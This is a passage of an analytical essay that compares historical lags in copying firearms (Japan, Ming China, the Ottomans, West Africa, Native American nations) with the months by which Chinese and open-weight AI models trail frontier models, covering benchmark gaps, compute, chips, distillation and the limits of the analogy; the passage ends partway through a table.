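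The latest estimate is Raschka's figure of 93 days on 3 December 2026, which applies to China because the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. These figures come from three different sets of tests, so we can't conclude from them that the gap has shrunk from eight months to three. CAISI's tests, which include unpublished ones, give the longest lags. On another index from Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

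China can look even closer when the gap is measured in score rather than in time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported in April that the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one. At about the same time, CAISI's tests showed that DeepSeek's new model was eight months behind.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could also widen to nine months because of export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation. Raschka's measurement a week later showed no sign of widening yet.

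### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a Chinese developer catching up quickly. It followed OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

DeepSeek's R1 beat the preview of OpenAI's o1 and came out 4.3 months after it. R1 scored lower than the full o1, which OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. Epoch AI puts R1 at 139.7 and the full o1 at 142.7, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. The lag behind the full o1 was therefore longer than the 34 days between the two releases, though people often describe R1 as its rival. The first Chinese model to score above the full o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, 7.2 months after o1 came out.

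R1 was still remarkable, because DeepSeek was among the first to copy the new method, ahead of some of OpenAI's closed rivals. Google released a reasoning model the day after R1, but it scored 3.5 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than R1 but came out five weeks later. In March 2025, Google passed the full o1, which had been the best model using the method, three and a half months after its release. Chinese developers took twice as long as Google to match o1.

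### The part of the lead that nobody outside can see

These lags leave out the time a developer holds a model before release. For example, Epoch AI dates the announcement of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The first Chinese model to score higher than o3 was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, which was 9.4 months after o3's release but 13.2 months after its announcement.

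The longer figure may be too long, because OpenAI could have improved o3 between the two dates. It could also be too short, since o3 must have existed in some form before OpenAI announced it.

To measure the lead from internal completion, we need to know how long both developers held their models back:

internal lead = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a rival finishes an equally capable model in August and releases it in September. The lag between releases is four months. But the leader held its model for four months and the rival held its model for one, so the leader's internal lead is 4 + 4 − 1, or seven months. If both had held their models for the same time, the release lag would have equaled the internal lead.

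Developers rarely publish completion dates, so nobody can calculate this internal lead for most models. A shrinking lag between releases doesn't prove that followers are catching up. If the leader in this example had waited until July to release its model, the lag between releases would have fallen from four months to two, but the internal lead would still have been seven months.

An unknown holding time distorts short lags the most in percentage terms. OpenAI released o3 117 days after announcing it. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.5 Pro for as long, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 as soon as it was ready, Anthropic's lag would have been 164 days instead of 47. Google's lag would have been 290 days instead of 173 if it had also released its model at once.

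A holding period can also give defenders more time to prepare, but only if the developer lets them use the model before its release. Google gave some partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 13 days before the public got it. Any security teams among those partners would have had that extra time.

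## How do the lags compare once the pace of progress is counted?

In calendar time, developers have matched rival AI models much faster than most societies learned to make guns. But guns improved slowly and AI models improve quickly, so a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. At the latest measured pace of AI progress, a model four months behind trails the leader by a larger factor than an army thirty years behind in musketry would have.

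### The lags in calendar time

Each table cell for the Ming arquebus has two figures. The first is measured from 1548, when Ming forces captured gunsmiths at Shuangyu, and the second from a probable earlier contact in 1521.

| Gun or AI measure | Use lag | Copying lag | Production lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, matchlock | 6 years (6–21) | 1–2 years (1–3) | about 30 years (10–38) |
| Ming China, folangji | about 5 years | about 5 years | roughly 12 years |
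| Ming China, arquebus | 12 years or less; 20 or more | under 10 years; 20 | 10 years or less; up to 37 |
| Ming China, Ottoman arquebus | 50 years or more | about 50 years | none recorded |
| Ming China, heavy cannon | up to about 35 years | not securely dated | not securely dated |
| Ottomans, cannon | 8–16 years | 67 years or less | not securely dated |
| Ottomans, handguns | 8–79 years | not securely dated | 128 years or less |
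| West Africa, muskets | about 140–185 years | none securely recorded | not reached by 1898 |
| West Africa, Gras rifle | not securely dated | 13 years or less | not securely dated |
| Eries | about 6 years or more | not reached | not reached |
| Mohawk | about 26–32 years | not reached | not reached |
| Southern New England and the Southwest | not securely dated | not reached | not reached |
| Open-weight models, ECI, early 2026 | about zero | 4–6 months | same as copying |
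| Open-weight models, Raschka's release-day figures | about zero | 2–6 months | same as copying |
| Open-weight models, private tests | about zero | 8–10 months | same as copying |
| Open-weight models, hacking | about zero | 4–7 months | same as copying |
| Open-weight models, time to match GPT-4 | about zero | about 14 months | same as copying |
| Open-weight models, time to match GPT-5 | about zero | 6–8 months | same as copying |
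| Chinese models, ECI, 2023–2025 | about zero | 7 months (4–14) | same as copying |
| Anthropic behind OpenAI, 2025–26 | about zero | 1.5–4 months | same as copying |
| Google behind the leader, 2025–26 | about zero | 4–8 months | same as copying |

The AI rows differ only in the copying column, which also allows the fairest comparison with guns. Japan took one to two years to copy guns, about as long as the 14 months open-weight developers took to match GPT-4. The other firmly estimated lags in copying guns range from 5 to 50 years, while most of the AI lags are under ten months.

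### Turning a lag into a factor

How much a lag matters depends on how far the leader moves during it. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every D months, and a follower stands where the leader stood L months ago. The leader has since doubled L/D times, so it is ahead by this factor:

factor = 2^(L/D)

If L equals D, the follower is behind by a factor of two. The same formula works in years.

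A lag of L years can be converted into a factor only if the follower's technology is L years old. West African states went more than 400 years without mass-producing muskets, but they weren't using fifteenth-century guns. They bought flintlocks from the same makers who supplied other customers, so their production lag can't be converted into a factor.

### How fast did guns improve?

In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, Hoffman (2011) estimated how many successful shots a minute the French army got from each infantryman. He multiplied assumed rates of loading and misfiring by the share of infantrymen who had guns.

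| Date | Successful shots per gun, per minute | Guns per infantryman | Successful shots per infantryman, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1700 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1750 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The last column rises tenfold in 150 years, which Hoffman gives as growth of 1.5% a year. At that rate, firepower doubles about every 47 years. An army 10 years behind would trail by a factor of 1.16, and an army 30 years behind by a factor of 1.56.

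Much of this growth came from giving guns to more soldiers, rather than from faster or more reliable guns. In 1600 most French infantrymen in Hoffman's calculation carried pikes. The bayonet later let a musketeer do a pikeman's job, so the army could give everyone a gun. The output of each gun rose only fourfold, or about 0.9% a year, and at that rate a thirty-year lag means a 1.32-fold difference in output per gun. Fire per infantryman also grew unevenly, by about 1.2% a year in the seventeenth century and 2.2% a year between 1700 and 1750, when the army adopted the paper cartridge and a better ramrod.

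These figures begin in 1600, after Japan and Ming China had copied the arquebus. For earlier guns, Hoffman relied on prices. If guns became cheaper relative to wages and materials, gunmakers must have been getting more out of the same labour and metal. In Frankfurt, metalworkers' productivity rose by 3% a year between 1399 and 1431 as they learned to cast handguns with less copper. French musket makers' productivity rose by only 0.1% to 0.4% a year between 1475 and 1792, depending on the estimation method, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Both are probably too low because Hoffman could not adjust for the better quality of later muskets.

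Over that range of 0.1% to 3% a year, a thirty-year lag gives a factor of 1.03 to 2.4. The French infantry figure of 1.56 is therefore a reasonable but imprecise middle value for the sixteenth century.

### How fast are AI models improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task to determine the task's length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time.

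In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. Across all its data, the doubling time was 6.5 months. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

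The next table applies the formula to each of these rates.

| Measure | Doubling time | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| French infantry fire, 1600–1750 | 47 years | 10 years: 1.16 | 30 years: 1.56 |
| AI task length, latest | 3.6 months | 4 months: 2.2 | 7 months: 3.8 |
| AI task length, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 4 months: 1.9 | 7 months: 3.1 |
| AI task length, whole period | 6.5 months | 4 months: 1.5 | 7 months: 2.1 |

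If the leader can finish a 40-hour task, a follower four months behind should be able to finish a task of about 18 hours, and a follower seven months behind a task of about 10 hours.

At the latest pace of AI progress, the difference between guns and AI reverses. The thirty-year gun lag is 90 times as long as the four-month AI lag, but it gives the smaller factor. An army would have had to be about 52 years behind in infantry fire to trail by as much as an AI model that is four months behind. Japan's two-year lag in copying guns gives a factor of only 1.03, which AI developers cover in about five days.

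However, if AI task length takes longer than about 6.2 months to double, the order reverses again, and a four-month AI lag represents a smaller factor of progress than the thirty-year gun lag. METR's doubling time for the whole period is slightly longer than 6.2 months, which makes the two lags about equal.

The 4-to-7-month range comes from AISI's tests of hacking, where progress has been slower than the latest METR figure implies. At Lyptus Research's doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks, that range converts to factors of 1.6 to 2.3. Lyptus's estimate of the open-weight lag was also 5.7 months, so open-weight models are behind by a factor of two on its figures.

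### Why the two factors measure different things

An army whose musketeers fire half as many successful shots can make up the difference with twice as many soldiers, if it can pay and feed them. But two copies of an AI model that can finish a 20-hour task may not be able to finish a 40-hour one together, just as two people who can each jump one metre can't jump two. Running a model for longer can help, as Lyptus found with hacking, but GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's long simulated attack.

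Doubling the task length isn't equally hard at every length, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons are now well past 30 minutes, so a twofold difference in horizon probably reflects a bigger difference in ability today than it did when horizons were a few minutes long.

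The formula does avoid one weakness in METR's data, because it uses only the doubling time and not the horizons themselves. The horizons are uncertain because few people attempted some of the tasks and some of those people failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change would put the four-month factor between 2.0 and 2.4. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time itself could be off.

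Progress on ordinary work may also be slower than progress on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from ECI scores gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best model of early September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

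If every model's horizon on real work were 133 times shorter than its test horizon, the factor between leader and follower would stay the same. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted. If horizons on real work doubled every 7.2 months, half as fast as on METR's tests, a four-month lag would give a factor of 1.5, slightly less than the factor for the thirty-year gun lag. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish the rate, but they are a good reason to treat 2.2 as a figure for well-defined software tasks rather than for AI work in general.

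Guns raise a different problem, because they improved in steps. An army ten years behind might have had the same matchlock as everyone else, or it might have missed the flintlock and been much weaker, but a smooth growth rate implies that it was always about 14% weaker. Hoffman's shot counts also leave out tactics, supply and money, and he says the ideal measure would be the cost of reaching a given level of military effectiveness.

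### The same lag can mean a wider gap in points

If the leader speeds up while the lag stays at four months, the gap in ECI scores grows. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The scores rose by about one point a month between the first two models and by 2.4 points a month between the last two. A follower four months behind would have trailed by about 4 points at the earlier pace and almost 10 at the later one.

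Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, but that doesn't explain the increase. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The choice of models exaggerates the increase, because GPT-5.5 was not the best model released that April. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day and scored 162 in Epoch AI's later data. With GPT-5.5 Pro as the middle point, a four-month lag equals about 5.5 points before April and 7.5 points after it. The gap then grows by about a third instead of more than doubling.

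A longer trend gives a steadier estimate of the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 4.7 points and a six-month lag to 7 points. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, which is closer to the six-month lag under its strict rule than to the four-month lag that allows for ties.

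Progress may have sped up again since. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and the 14-point trend would have brought the leader to about 168 by November, 6 points below Fable 5.2. That is only one model, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential data from the company, also points to faster progress. It estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The estimate has a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

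If the whole frontier sped up by a factor of 1.9, the ECI would rise by about 27 points a year, and a four-month lag would equal 9 points instead of 4.7. A follower whose lag held steady at four months would therefore fall further behind in ability. To stay only 4.7 points behind, it would have to cut its lag to about two months.

Few records allow a similar comparison for guns, but some prices survive. The Ming arsenal made 10,000 arquebuses in 1558, so China's production lag had ended by then. Yet in 1619 the official Xu Guangqi put the price of a matchlock at 150 grams of silver, about twice what a musket cost in England. Relative to food prices, guns were three to nine times as expensive in China as in England and France, according to Hoffman. He thinks there are too few prices for a firm conclusion, and the highest one may be for a special weapon. Still, the prices suggest that a country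 could make guns by the thousands and remain well behind on price.

### Counting users instead of first use

The use lag for AI is close to zero because it is measured only until the first customer. A fairer comparison with armies would measure the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

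Gun adoption looks much slower when measured from first contact. Gunners made up roughly 3% to 5% of the army that won at Nagashino, 32 years after matchlocks reached Japan. The Mohawk had guns for about 40% of their fighters 34 years after they first faced a gun.

But for most of those years, the Mohawk had no one willing to sell them guns. Once they found a willing seller, they reached 40% in about eight years, an average of 5 percentage points a year. US businesses have adopted AI only slightly faster, averaging about 6 points a year.

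These figures are only roughly comparable, and two differences between them make AI adoption look faster than it was. The Mohawk figure compares the number of guns with the number of fighters, while a company with a thousand employees may count as using AI even if only a few of them do. Some businesses also used other kinds of AI before ChatGPT, so their adoption began before the four-year count starts.

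## What made gun lags short or long, and do the same causes act on AI?

Access to cheap foreign guns best distinguishes the societies that only bought guns from those that made them. No society built a gun industry where traders sold muskets cheaply and in bulk. Without that supply, societies with skilled metalworkers and large armies usually built one. Similar causes affect AI unevenly. Skilled staff and published methods help followers match a leading model within months, but the chips that train and run models are much harder to copy.

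### Five causes and five societies

The table covers four likely causes. It omits a fifth, the difficulty of the gun itself, because all five societies met broadly similar shoulder guns.

| | Japan | Ming China | Ottomans | West Africa | Native American nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap foreign guns in bulk | No | No | No | Yes, from about 1700 | Yes, once sellers competed |
| Own saltpetre | Little before the 1570s | Yes | Yes | Probably little | No |
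| Metalworking skill | Swordsmiths | Gunmakers | Gun founders, many of them foreign | Blacksmiths who repaired guns | Gun repairs, but no gunmaking technology |
| Buyers for thousands of guns | Rival warlords | The court | The sultan | Several kingdoms | Few |
| **Made guns in the thousands** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Willing sellers shortened the use lag but lengthened the production lag. The Mohawk armed quickly once they found a seller. But being able to buy guns gave them and the Gold Coast kingdoms little reason to learn to make them. Samori Toure fits this pattern, since his smiths were copying rifles while the French were trying to control his supply of guns.

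Futa Jallon, the Mohawk before the 1630s and most nations of the Southwest are exceptions to the pattern. All of them were short of guns, which gave them a reason to make their own but not the ability, and none is known to have made any.

That ability came from metalworking skill. No Native nation had the technology to make a whole gun, so the Mohawk could not have responded to a shortage as Japan did. Futa Jallon is harder to explain, because West African smiths did forge iron. Their forges may not have been hot enough to make good barrels.

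Even skilled smiths usually needed a teacher, as they did on Tanegashima and in Guangdong. The exception among the well-recorded cases is the petard, which the Ottomans seem to have copied from captured samples alone.

Saltpetre had less effect on who made guns than on who could keep firing them. Japan made guns in the thousands while importing it.

A strong central state was not essential. Japan had dozens of warlords and no effective government, yet it reached large-scale gun production in about thirty years. Akwamu could raise 12,000 musketeers but bought their guns from ships. Gunmakers needed many orders, but it mattered little whether these came from one court or dozens of warlords.

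The difficulty of making a gun explains the lags least. Samori's smiths copied a cartridge rifle within 13 years, although nobody in the region had mass-produced the much simpler musket in 400 years. The Ming were slow to copy the Ottoman arquebus even though they were already making a similar gun by the thousand, so difficulty can't explain that delay either. Lack of need, and perhaps court politics, mattered more.

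Cheap imports are therefore the best single explanation for which societies made guns, but five cases are too few to isolate one cause. The three societies that made guns in bulk also had skilled metalworkers and large armies. Imports also don't explain how quickly societies adopted guns. The Ottoman Empire was not receiving large numbers of cheap foreign handguns, yet up to 128 years passed before its soldiers are known to have carried handguns in the thousands.

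### Buying a model and building one

Paid access to AI models is the closest counterpart to the musket trade. A business that can rent a leading model has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars building its own, just as a king who could buy cheap muskets had little reason to set up workshops.

Doubts about supply can change that calculation, as they did for Samori. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects governments to turn to open-weight models as their first foothold in AI they control. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also predicts new sources of funding for such models, as more people decide relying on one company for AI is risky.

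But cheap access does not discourage rival developers, because they want to sell models, not just use them. Such access may even help them, since they can study a competitor's product and train their own models on its answers. This is a major difference from the gun trade, in which most African and Native American buyers wanted guns for their own fighters and hunters.

### Chips are the scarce input

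Most followers lack computing power, which AI developers call "compute". According to Mantell and Stewart, 72% of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* explains that the underlying estimates combine customs records with data on domestic production, so China's share includes chips it made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and finds that their share had fallen over time.

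One reason is that US export controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In a study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI finds that Huawei's Chinese manufacturer fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026 has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are also weaker, its total output will supply less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's.

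Many of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. AI chips need fast, stacked memory, and China makes little of it. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese supplies alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Like saltpetre in sixteenth-century Japan, this memory is an input that a skilled maker has to import. But Japan's warlords seem to have imported enough saltpetre to fight large wars. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of the memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

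Chinese developers therefore prefer foreign chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also attributes this preference to the unstable and poorly documented software for Chinese chips. Smugglers supply some foreign chips. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent compute in other countries, which Epoch AI said US controls generally permitted when it studied smuggling.

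Legal exports could matter more than either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping the export controls, but its estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that China's own production is very small.

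### Skill and money

Followers are much stronger in skill. *China's drive toward self-reliance*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes a large talent pool and ample funding but lists access to advanced chips as a weakness. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also calls their talent world-class and says compute is what holds them back.

American companies still have an advantage in hiring. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

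Know-how spreads more easily in AI than it did in gunmaking. The merchant from Sakai had to live on Tanegashima to learn the trade, but AI researchers can read one another's papers. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, points out that Chinese developers openly build on their peers' innovations. He thinks advances spread faster this way than through Silicon Valley's habit of trading secrets among friends.

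Money from investors and customers supports AI development as bulk orders supported gunmaking, and a shortage of it may be the next constraint. In mid-2026 Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effect would appear in their models three to nine months later. Raschka's figure of 93 days for early December is therefore too early to test this forecast.

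### How followers keep pace with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Mantell and Stewart, or tenfold in about two and a half years. If leading developers' budgets grew at that rate and compute alone determined ability, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two and a half years behind. But Chinese models trailed by an average of only seven months from 2023 to 2025.

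Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways for followers to save compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' outputs. These narrow the gap only if they help followers more than leaders, since a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides become twice as efficient.

Epoch AI concludes that leading developers probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and AI developers use more of it for experiments than for anything else. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced several of the most important advances, including reasoning models. Scarcity can still encourage invention, because a developer with few chips has to use them well. A leader may also hesitate to try a risky method in an enormous training run.

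Copying methods has clearer benefits. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning method with about a tenth of the compute, though its compute figure for OpenAI's o1 is speculative. Knowing that something is possible can itself persuade rivals to put more effort into it.

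But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research compute. Leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their work.

Training time also affects the comparison with guns. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only 64 days after the closed model it matched. If a training run takes about three months, Moonshot probably started work before that closed model was public. Some of the shortest AI lags therefore reflect rivals working on similar ideas at the same time, whereas Tanegashima's smiths began only after they had seen a gun.

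Distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs, probably helps followers most. Epoch AI roughly guesses that it could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though not tenfold. Researchers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with only about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it. The method works less well when the student model is much smaller than its teacher. R1 scored 79.8% on one mathematics test, while a large student scored 72.6% and a very small one 28.9%. Lambert adds that models now learn more by practising tasks themselves, which makes a teacher's answers less useful.

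Followers save money on those practice tasks by waiting. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) explains that leading American developers pay enormous sums for new tasks and data, which suppliers later sell to followers at a steep discount. Lambert thinks that people who focus on distillation miss this, and that followers' methods of keeping up change as the field changes.

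Epoch AI and Lambert both think followers are more likely to stay a few months behind than to catch up. Epoch AI suggests that the gap in ability has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute has too. Lambert suggests that each further gain in performance may require multiplying the compute used, so a tenfold advantage in compute would give only a modest lead.

In February 2026, Lambert thought open-weight models would most likely stay six to nine months behind closed ones. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro later came closer than that on Raschka's measure, though private tests have shown longer lags. Lambert expects followers to struggle more as developers move from coding, which has plenty of public data, to specialised work in law, accounting and healthcare. Closed developers can also learn from the people who use their products for such work.

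### Does complexity make copying harder?

The difficulty of the gun explained little about how long societies took to adopt it, but modern weapons are far more complicated. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that greater complexity has made leading weapons much harder to copy. In their account, imitation is quick and cheap only if a country already has factories and engineers that can use foreign designs and the leader's know-how spreads easily. Complex weapons require more specialised industries, and much of the knowledge needed to make them comes from long experience and cannot be fully written down.

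A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Even the original maker can lose the necessary knowledge, as the United States did with Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that it had made in the 1980s. The US Navy needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce it.

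Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at copying. One is Germany's effort to match Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, which made all existing battleships obsolete in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval chief had obstructed research on the turbines such a ship needed. Yet Germany matched the new design within three to five years. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, the British hit their targets with 2.45% of their shells and the Germans with 2.3%.

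China had much more help with its J-20 stealth fighter. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for US stealth fighters, and China obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. China also spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20, after twenty years of work, was still inferior to the American F-22 because it was easier to detect and had weaker engines.

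Those periods have different starting points, however. Germany's three to five years are counted from the appearance of *Dreadnought*, while China's twenty are counted from the start of its own project, before the F-22 entered service. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017, so the comparable lag is 12 years. China still took more than twice as long as Germany, and its copy was weaker, but the difference is smaller than twenty years against three to five.

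The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli replied that second place may be worth little, because stealth aircraft have to evade radar that keeps improving and a small defect can expose them. This answers Farley on the combat value of China's J-20 stealth fighter, but China's lead over other countries suggests that money and effort still help a follower.

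Not all modern weapons are hard to copy. In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) observe that weak powers can now get precise weapons much more easily, and that many are cheap enough to use in large numbers. Gilli and Gilli accept that some weapons, such as missiles, are comparatively simple. Their argument is strongest for the most advanced aircraft and submarines.

A country can also copy a weapon without learning to use it well. According to a US Air Force analysis reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), China puts too much weight on stealth technology, while American success came from using stealth as one part of a wider air campaign. The air force is judging a rival and may be biased, but the Ming had a similar problem with soldiers who ignored the sights and the lock on their arquebuses.

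### Do short AI lags count against the argument?

Chinese developers have matched leading AI models within months, even though the models are extremely complex. This complexity is less of an obstacle than an aircraft's because a training algorithm sets a model's weights, whereas engineers have to design an aircraft's parts and make them work together. A follower does not need to know what each weight does. Small flaws also matter less, since a model that answers slightly worse than the leader is still useful for most work.

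Chips fit the argument much better. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, even with foreign parts and a large stockpile of memory. Epoch AI expects them to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Chinese developers can match American models quickly partly because they can buy, rent or smuggle chips that China cannot yet make.

Short AI lags therefore count against a general rule that complex technology takes longer to copy, but Gilli and Gilli were writing about weapons. They did predict that countries would find it hard to build AI into weapons, but benchmark lags don't measure that difficulty. They were also interested in whether a follower ever catches up with the leader, not how soon it reaches the leader's earlier position. By that standard, Chinese developers had not caught up by the end of 2025, since American models had led the ECI throughout the previous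 three years.

Benchmarks may also make followers look closer than they are. Gilli and Gilli found important differences between China's J-20 and the F-22, which many observers thought China had copied because the two jets look alike. Interconnects likewise finds closed models more robust and useful than open-weight models with similar scores. This difference could add months to the AI lag, but there is no evidence that it adds years.

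Theft would also be more useful with AI than with guns, because a thief with a model's weights and enough chips would have a working model, not just a design to build from.

### The cost of copying and the cost of running

A gunsmith had to repeat nearly all the work for every gun, while anyone can duplicate downloaded weights for almost nothing. But every copy in use needs chips, which factories have to make one by one, as smiths made guns. Interconnects describes the cost of training a strong model just below the frontier as small compared with the cost of running models at scale. If the United States and China each used all the compute delivered to them since 2022 to run the same open-weight model, the United States could run about seven copies for every one in China. The real ratio would differ, because developers also use chips for training and Chinese companies rent some abroad.

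In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A hacker may need only one computer with such a card, but a government that wants AI to do a large share of its office work needs data centres full of chips.

The production lag for AI is therefore close to the copying lag only for developers that can buy or rent enough chips. If a country had to make its own chips, the output of its chip factories would be the better comparison with the Ming arsenal's 10,000 arquebuses. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, and in 2026 the company will produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

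## What can the gun record tell us about how long an AI lead lasts?

The gun record is a poor basis for forecasting how long an AI lead will last. Some societies made guns in the thousands within a few decades of first contact and others never did, so one society's lag doesn't reliably predict another's. AI developers also already use their models for research, which could lengthen a leader's gap. Muskets never helped anyone design better muskets, so gun lags don't reflect this effect.

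### The inference, step by step

To get from "guns spread quickly" to "AI leads will erode quickly", an argument needs at least four premises:

1. Societies that met early guns soon made their own.
2. Those societies are a fair sample, so a new follower will probably take about as long as they did.
3. Developers trying to match a frontier AI model are in much the same position as those societies.
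4. AI will not speed up the leader's research more than its followers' research.

The first premise holds only for selected cases. Smiths on Tanegashima and defectors in Guangdong copied foreign guns within about five years. But Ming China took about 50 years to copy the Ottoman arquebus, and West African states and Native American nations never made muskets in bulk. Changing "made" to "used" would make the premise true in more cases, but the premise would then support only a claim about how soon customers can rent the leader's models.

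### Predicting one society from the other four

If the societies were a fair sample of followers, the production lags of any four should roughly predict the fifth. One test is to predict each society's lag from the other four, using their two middle values as the range. In the table, "never" means not within the period on record and counts as longer than any number of years. The Ming figure is for the arquebus, counted from 1521.

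| Society | Other four lags, in order | Predicted range | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 37, 128, never, never | 128 years to never | about 30 years |
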